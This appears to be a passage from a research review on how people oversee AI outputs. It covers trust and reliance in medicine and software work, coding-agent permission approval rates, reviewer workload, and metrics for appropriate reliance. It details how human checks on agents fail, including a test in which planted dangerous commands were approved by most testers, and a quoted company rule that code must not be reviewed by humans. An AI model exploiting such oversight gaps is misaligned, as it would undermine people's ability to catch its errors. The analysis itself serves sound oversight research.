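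The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of that difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. That part may be small, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so the physicians left most of its potential help unused.

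Goh and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that physicians may have anchored on their own first diagnosis. If so, anchoring can keep people from accepting an AI system's errors as well as its corrections.

The physicians in the Pakistan trial had all taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped at all, only that it didn't prevent the errors from doing harm. The trial also can't show whether distrust helped, because its main outcome was a reasoning score and the secondary outcome in its registry entry, *Trust or Verify?*, was a diagnosis score. These scores can't distinguish a physician who doubted ChatGPT but followed it from one who trusted it completely.

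Xu and colleagues are more optimistic about expertise. They found that wrong AI suggestions had almost no effect on the accuracy of the primary care physicians in their study, and concluded that the physicians had resisted those suggestions. However, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time before they saw the AI's answer. A physician who would have been wrong anyway can adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis without becoming less accurate, so steady accuracy is weak evidence that the physicians rejected bad advice.

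The count of deferential participants has the same weakness. If the cases the AI got wrong were as hard as the others, a physician working without the AI would have missed both of any two such cases about 78% of the time (0.885²), and so would have been counted as deferential. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found a larger share of deferential participants among them than among physicians. This may be because physicians are harder to mislead, or only because they know more dermatology.

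Knowledge of the subject probably still makes a difference, since people need it to see what is wrong with a plausible explanation. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead. Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment supports this, since radiologists did better than other physicians when the advice was wrong, though still not well.

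In *Personalized to Persuade*, people who reported greater familiarity with AI rated the assistant as less competent but were more likely to follow its arguments. In standardised units, their lower trust should have reduced reliance by about 0.03 (0.137 × 0.209), but familiarity was directly associated with an increase of 0.18. They may have followed the arguments while thinking little of the assistant, or overrated their own ability to judge its advice. The experiment tested neither explanation, and it measured trust only after people had made their decisions.

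### How to tell the explanations apart

Inattention has the best experimental support, and it is also the process that distrust should do the most to reduce. Several older experiments and Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment found that people check systems more when they trust them less. The most likely reason distrust so often makes little difference is that checking fails. People look at the evidence without taking it in, or they read a persuasive explanation and see what it led them to expect. Anchoring would explain more directly why distrust doesn't help, but the evidence on anchoring to AI outputs is mixed.

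An experiment could separate these processes by lowering some people's trust and then changing how everyone works. Participants would review outputs containing errors planted by the researchers. Before the task, a random half would watch the system fail several times, and everyone would then rate their trust in it. Another group would work without the system, to show how many mistakes people make on their own.

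| Process | Effect of lower trust on errors accepted | Change that should reduce errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Checking too little | Clear fall | Removing competing tasks |
| Looking without taking it in | Little change, despite more checking | Making people write down what the evidence shows |
| Anchoring | Little change | Having people answer before they see the output |
| Blending | Smaller shifts towards wrong figures | Making people accept or reject the output outright |
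| Implicit liking for automation | Little change in people who like it implicitly | None of these changes |
| Convincing explanations | Small fall while people can read the explanation | Removing the explanation |

Eye tracking would show whether distrustful participants fail to look at the evidence or look at it and miss the error. Comparing explanations of correct and incorrect outputs would also help. If distrustful participants accept both kinds of output more often when they can read an explanation, the explanation is persuading them without helping them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

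Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose lower trust reduces the share of errors that people accept from 40% to 30%. If each person reviewed one error, the experiment would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Showing that an explanation shrinks the effect of lower trust by 10 percentage points would take about 700 people in each of four groups. Having each person review several errors would reduce those numbers, but people who discover one error may become more careful with the next.

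## What happens when people oversee AI at work?

People who oversee AI at work approve most of what it produces, although many of them say they don't fully trust it. Surveys measure the distrust and software logs record the approvals, but the two seldom cover the same people. These records also rarely include how many approved outputs were wrong, so it is hard to judge from them whether people approve too much.

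### Surveys of distrust and use

Two in three Americans who use AI say they don't trust AI tools but use them anyway, according to Ipsos' poll summary, *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway*. The summary gives no date, sample size or exact wording. The wording could matter a good deal, because people who are shown a single statement that combines distrust and use may agree with it even if only half of it applies to them.

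Ipsos also found that only 29% of users skip checking the AI's work because they trust it. The others may check everything, check occasionally, or skip checks for another reason, such as lack of time. In a separate question, most people who were familiar with AI trusted it to be accurate, and their trust dropped mainly on privacy. Ipsos suggests that privacy may be the main reason for the "I use it anyway" answer. If so, much of this distrust has little to do with catching errors, because people who fear that a chatbot will leak their data can keep secrets from it and still accept its arithmetic.

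A newer Gallup and Microsoft poll in 37 countries asked specifically about accuracy. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that daily users tended to trust AI to provide accurate information, though some people who felt positive about AI said they didn't trust its results. Gallup could not tell whether trust leads people to use AI or using it leads them to trust it.

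Neither poll measured reliance, because a person can use a tool and still check everything it produces. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for relevant court cases every day, looks up each one, and discards those that don't exist. A colleague asks only once a month but pastes the answer into a court filing without checking it. The colleague relies more on the chatbot, and is more likely to file its errors, despite using it less often.

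### What programmers say about trusting and checking

Surveys of programmers have used more precise questions. *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), from the programming website Stack Overflow, received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 of the respondents answered a question about how much they trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
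| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow counts more than 87% of respondents as having some trust in AI's output, up from 31% in 2025. This increase doesn't mean that confidence has nearly tripled, because the 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks or only when they can check its output. The most popular answer is a sensible policy for an overseer, but we can't tell from it whether the people who chose it verify the output, or what they do when verifying is hard.

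Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents who use coding assistants or agents use them daily, so most of these users have plenty of output to verify. The survey's results may not hold for programmers in general because, as Our World in Data points out, anyone can take part and Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list.

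Sonar (2026), a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, while 48% said they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it to a project. If both figures cover the same developers, at least 48% neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it (96% + 52% − 100%).

That is a large overlap, but the questions were about fully trusting AI code and always checking it. A developer who expects AI code to work 95% of the time, and checks everything except changes to the colour of a button, does neither. They would count towards Sonar's "verification gap" even though they oversee the code well.

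### What developers let coding agents do

Besides writing code, a coding agent can run commands and change files on the developer's computer. Developers say they closely control these actions. In an April 2026 survey of 1,100 people for Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 60% said they blocked agents from making unapproved changes, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

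Logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are broadly consistent with those answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips requests for permission. But when Claude Code did ask for permission, users gave it 97% of the time. A developer can therefore truthfully say that an agent changes nothing without approval, even while approving almost everything.

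Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for individual requests as a sign that many people click through them out of habit. That may be right, but Anthropic also says that most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A plan contains more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder, so people who read both equally carefully would still reject more plans.

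Anthropic also commissioned a test in which the right answer was known. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

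This is much better evidence of poor oversight than the 97% approval rate, but it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of their own. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the results when it announced an automated replacement for these requests, which gave it an interest in showing that people review them badly. It reported no trust ratings, so the testers who approved the command may have trusted the agent completely.

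In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about their concerns and their approvals. Most were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets (68%), writing insecure code (64%) and running unsafe commands (62%). Yet 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The seven types included reading sensitive files, using the internet and running destructive commands.

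Since 63% also said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, at least 27% must have required them and often approved without looking closely.

Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not much more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. An agent can delete a file or send data elsewhere without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code would not reveal it.

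Developers who knew about past problems weren't more cautious either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

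These are the most direct figures on worry and approval in the same working developers, but they are self-reported. Concern about leaks also differs somewhat from distrust, because a person can worry a great deal about an accident they think is unlikely.

### Experience, approvals and interruptions

Developers who have used an agent for longer approve fewer of its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

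Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would mean that people can still oversee an agent whose actions they approve automatically. But part of the increase in interruptions comes from the change of setting. A user who approves every command can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while a user who has turned off the requests has to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually keen, and may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start.

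Many interruptions had nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, people had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, so if the same mix applies to them, they interrupt to add context or correct something in about 3% of turns (0.32 × 9%). Whether that is enough depends on how often the agent goes wrong.

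### What chatbot users question

Chatbot users seldom have to approve anything, but their next message sometimes shows whether they questioned an answer. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's reply. The conversations came from two collections, one of publicly shared chats and one of chats that people had agreed to contribute.

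A language model classified the replies. A reply counted as "checking" if it asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?", and as "challenging" if it disputed the answer or proposed a correction. Among replies to answers that contained something checkable, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer.

Some users who carried on may have looked the answer up elsewhere, so carrying on does not always show reliance. But the study left out answers that got no reply, so its figures miss people who read an answer, believed it and closed the window, which is the plainest form of reliance. Some checks were also weak, since asking a chatbot whether it is sure only produces another answer from the same source.

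Scrutiny was heavily concentrated in a small share of conversations. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five exchanges that a user could have questioned. In the tenth with the most scrutiny, users checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers. About 14% of technical-help conversations fell into this group, compared with 5% of those about writing. One likely reason is that faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a false claim in an essay doesn't.

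The answers often gave users little help in checking a claim. About 32% appealed to research, reports, experts or other authorities, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The automatic detector sometimes mistook other phrases for appeals to authority, but correcting for this would still leave about 16 appeals for every address. Under the cost-of-checking rule, we would expect people to question fewer answers when they have to find the source themselves.

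Biswas and Lin had no record of which answers were right or how much users trusted the chatbot. The 28.7% that users scrutinized could therefore include every wrong answer or very few of them.

### What a high approval rate cannot show

An approval rate has the same weakness when nobody knows how many outputs were wrong. At most, it sets a limit on how many errors the overseer can have caught:

share of errors caught ≤ share of outputs rejected / share of outputs that are wrong

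Suppose an overseer approves 97% of outputs and rejects 3%, as Claude Code's users did with permission requests.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Most errors the overseer can have caught | Fewest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 3% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 30% | 0% |
| 30% | 10% | 0% |

An approval rate alone doesn't show that an overseer caught any errors, because the overseer might have rejected only good outputs. If 3% or fewer of the outputs were wrong, an overseer who approved 97% could have caught every error or none of them. If more than 3% were wrong, some errors must have got through.

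Most rejections may also have little to do with danger. If 1% of Claude Code's commands were dangerous, and users refused 13.6% of those, dangerous commands would make up only 0.136 percentage points of the 3% that users reject. More than nine in ten rejections would then be of commands that were merely unnecessary, badly timed or not what the user wanted. A rise in the rejection rate would therefore not be enough to show that overseers were catching more dangerous commands.

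A change in the rate over time is just as ambiguous. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they had become less careful or because there was less to correct.

The same calculation applies to the Polish job centres, where counsellors changed 0.58% of the profiles the software assigned. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, these changes corrected at most 5.8% of the errors. If only 0.5% were wrong, the counsellors could have corrected them all.

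In medicine, an override rate is useful only if each patient is also diagnosed independently, including patients about whom the physician and the AI agreed. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan used written cases, so it doesn't show how often physicians override wrong advice about real patients. Neither that trial nor the Polish records include both an override rate from real work and the share of AI outputs that were correct. Employers can get both by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases.

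### More work for each reviewer

Working conditions can make people accept AI outputs whatever they think of the system. The most detailed evidence concerns workload and comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

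The company roughly reached its target. But the number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

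Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share that received a written comment fell from about 44% to 31% (39/89 and 21/68). The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment. This would happen if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the other pull requests without it.

It isn't proof, because a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say about it. Reviewers may also have come to think better of AI-written code, or left more checking to the automated reviewers. He and colleagues did not ask the reviewers, and treat the trend in reviewing as a description, not an estimate of the effect of workload.

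The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but developers undo a change only after they discover a serious problem with it. The company still merged most pull requests, which He and colleagues consider weak evidence of quality because a lenient reviewer approves more of them.

Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 24 developers with heavy review loads described the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-assisted code, which can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. The Army aviators in the flight simulator were also more willing to accept automation when they felt busier.

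*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects run by 224 organisations that work on AI. People typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, so it may come from a small number of prolific contributors whose work gets little review.

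Evidence on the time available for each case is weaker. The Polish counsellors' interviews were short, but the researchers did not compare hurried counsellors with unhurried ones.

### Many approvals in a row

The number of approvals may matter separately from the total workload, because each harmless request gives people another reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers fits this explanation, as does older research, cited by Wu and colleagues, in which people paid less attention to a security warning the more often they saw it.

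Asking people for permission also doesn't guarantee that they understand what they are permitting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier studies, including some on Android app permissions. A phone app asks for access to something recognisable, such as the camera, whereas a coding agent may ask to run a command it has just written.

Long tasks make the problem worse. On the service businesses use to build their own tools with Claude, Anthropic found that humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore oversee agents least closely on the tasks that are hardest to get right.

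### Required use and quotas

Some employers leave staff little choice about using AI. He et al. mention that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Under rules like these, engineers who think a tool is poor will use it anyway to keep their jobs, so frequent use is almost no evidence that they trust it.

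An engineer who is required to use an AI agent can ask it for code, delete most of it and still satisfy the employer, because the requirement doesn't extend to accepting the output. A quota for finished work puts more pressure on review, because sending code back delays a colleague's progress towards the target. There is no direct evidence that this pressure made reviewers more lenient at the company that wanted to double its output. He and colleagues found that output barely changed when the company announced the target, but rose when individual developers began using AI.

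An employer can also take the decision away from reviewers. *Level Up!* quotes an instruction that StrongDM gave its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." People at such a company let AI code through regardless of what they think of it.

### Explanations and blame

Polish counsellors had to type a justification when they changed a profile, but not when they accepted one. This rule probably helped keep overrides rare, but the researchers had no comparison group without it, so its effect is unknown. An employer could test the effect by asking a random half of overseers to justify a random sample of their acceptances as well.

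Blame can have a similar effect. Suppose an overseer thinks an output is wrong with probability q. If they follow it and it is wrong, they suffer blame F. If they depart from it and it was right, they suffer blame D. Blame alone then gives them a reason to depart only if

q > D/(F + D)

When the two kinds of blame are equal, the overseer should depart from any output that is more likely wrong than right. But if managers treat "I followed the system" as an excuse, D may be four times F, and the threshold rises from 50% to 80%. An overseer who is 70% sure that an output is wrong would still approve it. If managers punished missed errors four times as severely as mistaken departures, the threshold would fall to 20%, and the overseer would reject many outputs that were probably right.

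Neither the Polish research nor the studies of software developers measured how much blame people expected for each kind of mistake, so they provide no direct evidence that expecting blame makes people rely on AI. The closest finding is about responsibility in general. In a survey of 448 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, developers accepted less AI autonomy for work whose outcome they were responsible for. The survey did not test whether developers would overrule an AI system when their manager was likely to side with it.

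## How can appropriate reliance be measured?

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know which outputs were right and separately count the right and wrong outputs that a person accepted. Many studies instead report a single number, such as how often people agreed with the system, which can be the same for two very different overseers.

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an invoice matches its order, and gets 80 right. Reviewers A and B each check all 100 answers. Rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one, so a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer ends up right.

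| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 76 | 79 |
| Right outputs rejected | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 14 | 11 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 6 | 9 |

### Agreement and accuracy

The simplest measure is

agreement rate = outputs accepted / all outputs

The agreement rate is 90% for both reviewers, but B's final answers are right 88% of the time (79 + 9) and A's only 82% of the time (76 + 6). An employer can calculate an agreement rate without knowing which outputs were right. That makes it easy to collect, but it also means the rate can't be used to tell that B is right more often than A.

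Sixteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured final accuracy, the share of a person's final answers that are right, which made it the most common measure. It separates A from B, but it doesn't show how a reviewer reached their score. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who accepts everything scores 80%, and so does one who catches ten errors and wrongly rejects ten right outputs.

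Accuracy can also rise simply because people accept more of an AI system's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice, right or wrong, will raise this kind of score.

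### Overreliance and underreliance rates

Counting right and wrong outputs separately gives two rates:

overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

underreliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Reviewer A's overreliance rate is 70% (14/20) and B's is 55% (11/20). B's underreliance rate is also lower, at about 1% (1/80) compared with A's 5% (4/80).

*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in companies, includes the reviewer catch rate, which is the share of seeded errors that a reviewer detects. This equals 100% minus the overreliance rate, so A's catch rate is 30% and B's is 45%.

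The share of errors a reviewer catches is misleading on its own, because a reviewer who rejects every output catches them all. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, warn that a test which scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. A test of appropriate reliance must therefore also include sound outputs and count how many of them people reject.

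Even with both rates, some reviewers are hard to compare. If one catches more errors than another but also rejects more correct outputs, the first may be better at spotting errors or just more inclined to reject outputs.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates those two possibilities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task in which the signals are cues to a problem.

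Suppose every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some errors look fine and some right outputs look odd. The reviewer rejects any output that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion and written c. Sensitivity, written d', is how much more suspicion wrong outputs arouse than right ones, on average.

If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, then

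d' = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong outputs rejected) + z(share of right outputs rejected)]

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.64.

Reviewer A rejects 30% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, so their sensitivity, d', is −0.52 + 1.64, or about 1.1. Reviewer B rejects 45% of the wrong outputs and 1.25% of the right ones, for a d' of about 2.1. Someone who couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones would reject the same share of each and have a d' of 0. The reviewers' criteria are close, about 1.1 for A and 1.2 for B, so nearly all of B's advantage is in sensitivity.

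Positive values of c here mean reluctance to reject. The sign depends on what researchers treat as the signal, so anyone comparing criteria across papers has to check that first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI models that check recommendations, uses the same convention, but in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) a negative value means a tendency to accept advice.

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports real figures that allow the same calculation. Its 131 participants sorted images into two categories, such as real photographs and AI-generated ones, with advice from a simulated AI system. They accepted 85.5% of the correct advice and 45.2% of the incorrect advice. Treating all their answers as one person's gives a d' of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.5. As a group, they were roughly as sensitive as reviewer A but more willing to reject advice.

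Peters and Scharlau's d' measures how well people told the image categories apart. It averaged 0.95 when people worked alone, 2.46 when the advice was right and 0.28 when it was wrong. The differences show how much the advice helped or harmed people's judgement of the images. This d' is easy to confuse with an overseer's sensitivity to errors, which is how well they tell right advice from wrong.

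A low d' isn't necessarily the overseer's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also covers whether the relevant cues are accessible and arrive in time. If a system reports only that an invoice matches its order, without showing the order, even a careful reviewer has little basis for checking the match.

### What suspicion changes

Suppose reviewer A sees the system make an embarrassing mistake and becomes more suspicious of it, without getting better at spotting errors. Reviewer A now catches 10 of the 20 errors instead of 6. With d' still at 1.12, the share of right outputs that A rejects has a z-score of 0 − 1.12 = −1.12, which corresponds to 13.1%, or about 10.5 of the 80. Accuracy falls from 82% to 79.5%, slightly below the 80% that A would get by accepting everything.

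Whether this is a change for the worse depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a colleague takes another look at every rejected output, so a wrong rejection costs only some time, whereas an accepted error goes straight into the accounts and costs five times as much. The total loss is then

loss = 5 × wrong outputs accepted + right outputs rejected

A's loss fell from 74 (5 × 14 + 4) to 60.5 (5 × 10 + 10.5), so A is now more useful even though it is less accurate.

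With these costs, a reviewer should reject any output that they think is more than one-sixth likely to be wrong. The best criterion is

c = (1/d') × ln[(right outputs/wrong outputs) × (cost of a wrong rejection/cost of a missed error)]

For A this is ln(4 × 1/5)/1.12, or about −0.2, far below A's original 1.1. The table shows what each reviewer could achieve.

| | Errors missed | Right outputs rejected | Accuracy | Loss |
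|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 4 | 82% | 74 |
| A, more suspicious | 10 | 10.5 | 79.5% | 60.5 |
| A, best criterion | 4.5 | 28.7 | 67% | 51 |
| B | 11 | 1 | 88% | 56 |
| B, best criterion | 2.4 | 13.6 | 84% | 26 |

To get the lowest loss, A would have to reject about 34 more of every 100 outputs than they did at first, and would then be right only two-thirds of the time. An employer that rewarded A for accuracy would discourage this change. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, A's best criterion would be about 1.2 and their accuracy would be about 82.1%, so A was already almost as accurate as their sensitivity allowed.

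B's lowest possible loss is about half of A's. A couldn't match it just by becoming more suspicious, because distrust moves the criterion, and A would need greater sensitivity to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Distrust can improve sensitivity indirectly if it leads people to make checks that reveal errors. But someone who rejects more outputs without learning more about them will also reject more right ones.

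A system can also change people's criterion, the amount of evidence they require before reaching a conclusion, without anyone intending it. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an AI recommendation can change an analyst's criterion, and ordinary performance measures may not reveal the change.

### What a first answer adds

The overreliance rate doesn't show whether the system misled anyone, because A might have got some of those 14 cases wrong without help. In most experiments, participants therefore give a first answer before they see the system's advice.

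Suppose A and B are each right 70% of the time on their own, their errors are independent of the system's, and they keep their answer whenever the system agrees. The table shows how many of their final answers are right.

| First answer and output | Cases | A | A, more suspicious | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Reviewer wrong, system right | 24 | 20 | 13.5 | 23 |
| Reviewer right, system wrong | 14 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
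| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 79.5 | 88 |

The reviewer and the system initially disagree in 38 cases, and

switch rate = changes to the system's answer / initial disagreements

A changes 20 wrong first answers and 8 right ones, for a switch rate of 74% (28/38). B changes 23 wrong ones and 5 right ones, also 74%. The switch rate leaves out cases in which the person would have agreed with the system anyway, so it measures the system's influence better than the agreement rate does, but it doesn't show whether that influence was good.

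When the answers are numbers, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the system's figure that a person moves, as Love and colleagues did with their blue and orange patterns. On a yes-or-no question the weight can only be 0 or 1, so its average is the switch rate. An average of 0.5 on numerical questions could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half of the people adopted the advice and half ignored it. The measure also breaks down when the advice is close to the first answer. Someone who starts at 100, sees advice of 101 and settles on 103 gets a weight of 3. (The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix is upside down, and would give a weight of 2 to someone who moved halfway.)

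Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that use both the first answers and the right answers:

relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the system right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases where the person was right and the system wrong

A scores 83% (20/24) for relative AI reliance and 43% (6/14) for relative self-reliance. B scores 96% and 64%. When A becomes more suspicious, relative AI reliance falls to 56% and relative self-reliance rises to 71%.

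Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the system initially agree, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person relied on. That makes sense for studying advice, but an overseer's job includes catching errors that they would have made themselves. B kept 64% of their right answers when the system was wrong, but caught only 45% of all its errors. The two figures differ because of the six cases that B and the system both got wrong, which neither of Schemmer and colleagues' measures counts.

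The two measures need to be read together. Someone who switches to the AI's answer at random in 30% of disagreements will score about 30% for relative AI reliance and 70% for relative self-reliance. Random switching at any rate gives scores that add up to about 100%, so a higher total is evidence of some ability to tell when to switch.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Those who got no explanations kept 72% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same group also kept 70% of their wrong answers when the advice was right, so they had mostly stuck to their first answers whether or not the advice was correct.

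People who saw which words had influenced the AI switched to the right answer more often than people who saw no explanation (39%, a borderline significant increase) and kept about as many of their right answers (69%). The two percentages add up to 108%, compared with 101% without explanations, which suggests a small improvement in judgement.

Other explanations seem to change only how readily people switch. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only highlighted features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Measuring only relative AI reliance would have made the examples look like an improvement. Both estimates were imprecise, with intervals from about 1 point or less to more than 20.

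Researchers also use "overreliance" for different calculations. Of the 20 wrong outputs, A accepted 14 (70%). Of the 14 wrong outputs where A was right at first, A accepted 8 (57%). The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those 8 cases by all 38 initial disagreements (21%). All three figures describe the same behaviour, so a reader can't compare overreliance rates between experiments without checking the denominators.

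Of the 22 experiments in that review, ten measured reliance by whether people accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two measured whether the system's influence left people better or worse off than they would have been on their own.

### Relying at the wrong rate or in the wrong cases

All of these measures classify a decision by its outcome. If a person has good reason to think an output is 90% likely to be right, accepting it is sensible, but that decision counts as overreliance in the one case in ten where the output is wrong.

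In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the person's first answer and the system's output and chooses between them. They divide the person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

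In the example, an ideal reviewer who always knew whom to believe would get 94 answers right, missing only the six that both the person and the system got wrong. This reviewer would switch to the system's answer in 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%. Always following the system, which is the more accurate of the two, would get 80 right, so choosing between the two answers case by case can add at most 14 correct answers.

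A switched 28 times. The best way to use 28 switches would be to correct all 24 wrong first answers and spoil only 4 right ones, for a total of 90. Guo and colleagues' two measures are then

reliance loss = (best possible score − best score at the person's switch rate)/possible gain

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's switch rate − actual score)/possible gain

| | A | A, more suspicious | B |
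|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 74% | 46% | 74% |
| Best score at that switch rate | 90 | 87.5 | 90 |
| Actual score | 82 | 79.5 | 88 |
| Reliance loss | 29% | 46% | 29% |
| Discrimination loss | 57% | 57% | 14% |

By this definition, A at first relies on the system too much (74% against an ideal of 63%) and later too little (46%). After becoming suspicious, A gets 2.5 fewer answers right, because reliance loss grows while discrimination loss stays the same. B also relies on the system too much, but is much better at choosing when to rely on it.

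The ideal reviewer sets a very high standard. A reviewer who knew only the totals, and couldn't tell one disagreement from another, could do no better than follow the system every time and get 80 right. Guo and colleagues address this by calculating an upper and a lower estimate of the ideal score. The lower estimate groups similar cases, so the ideal decision-maker can't treat each case as if the answer were known.

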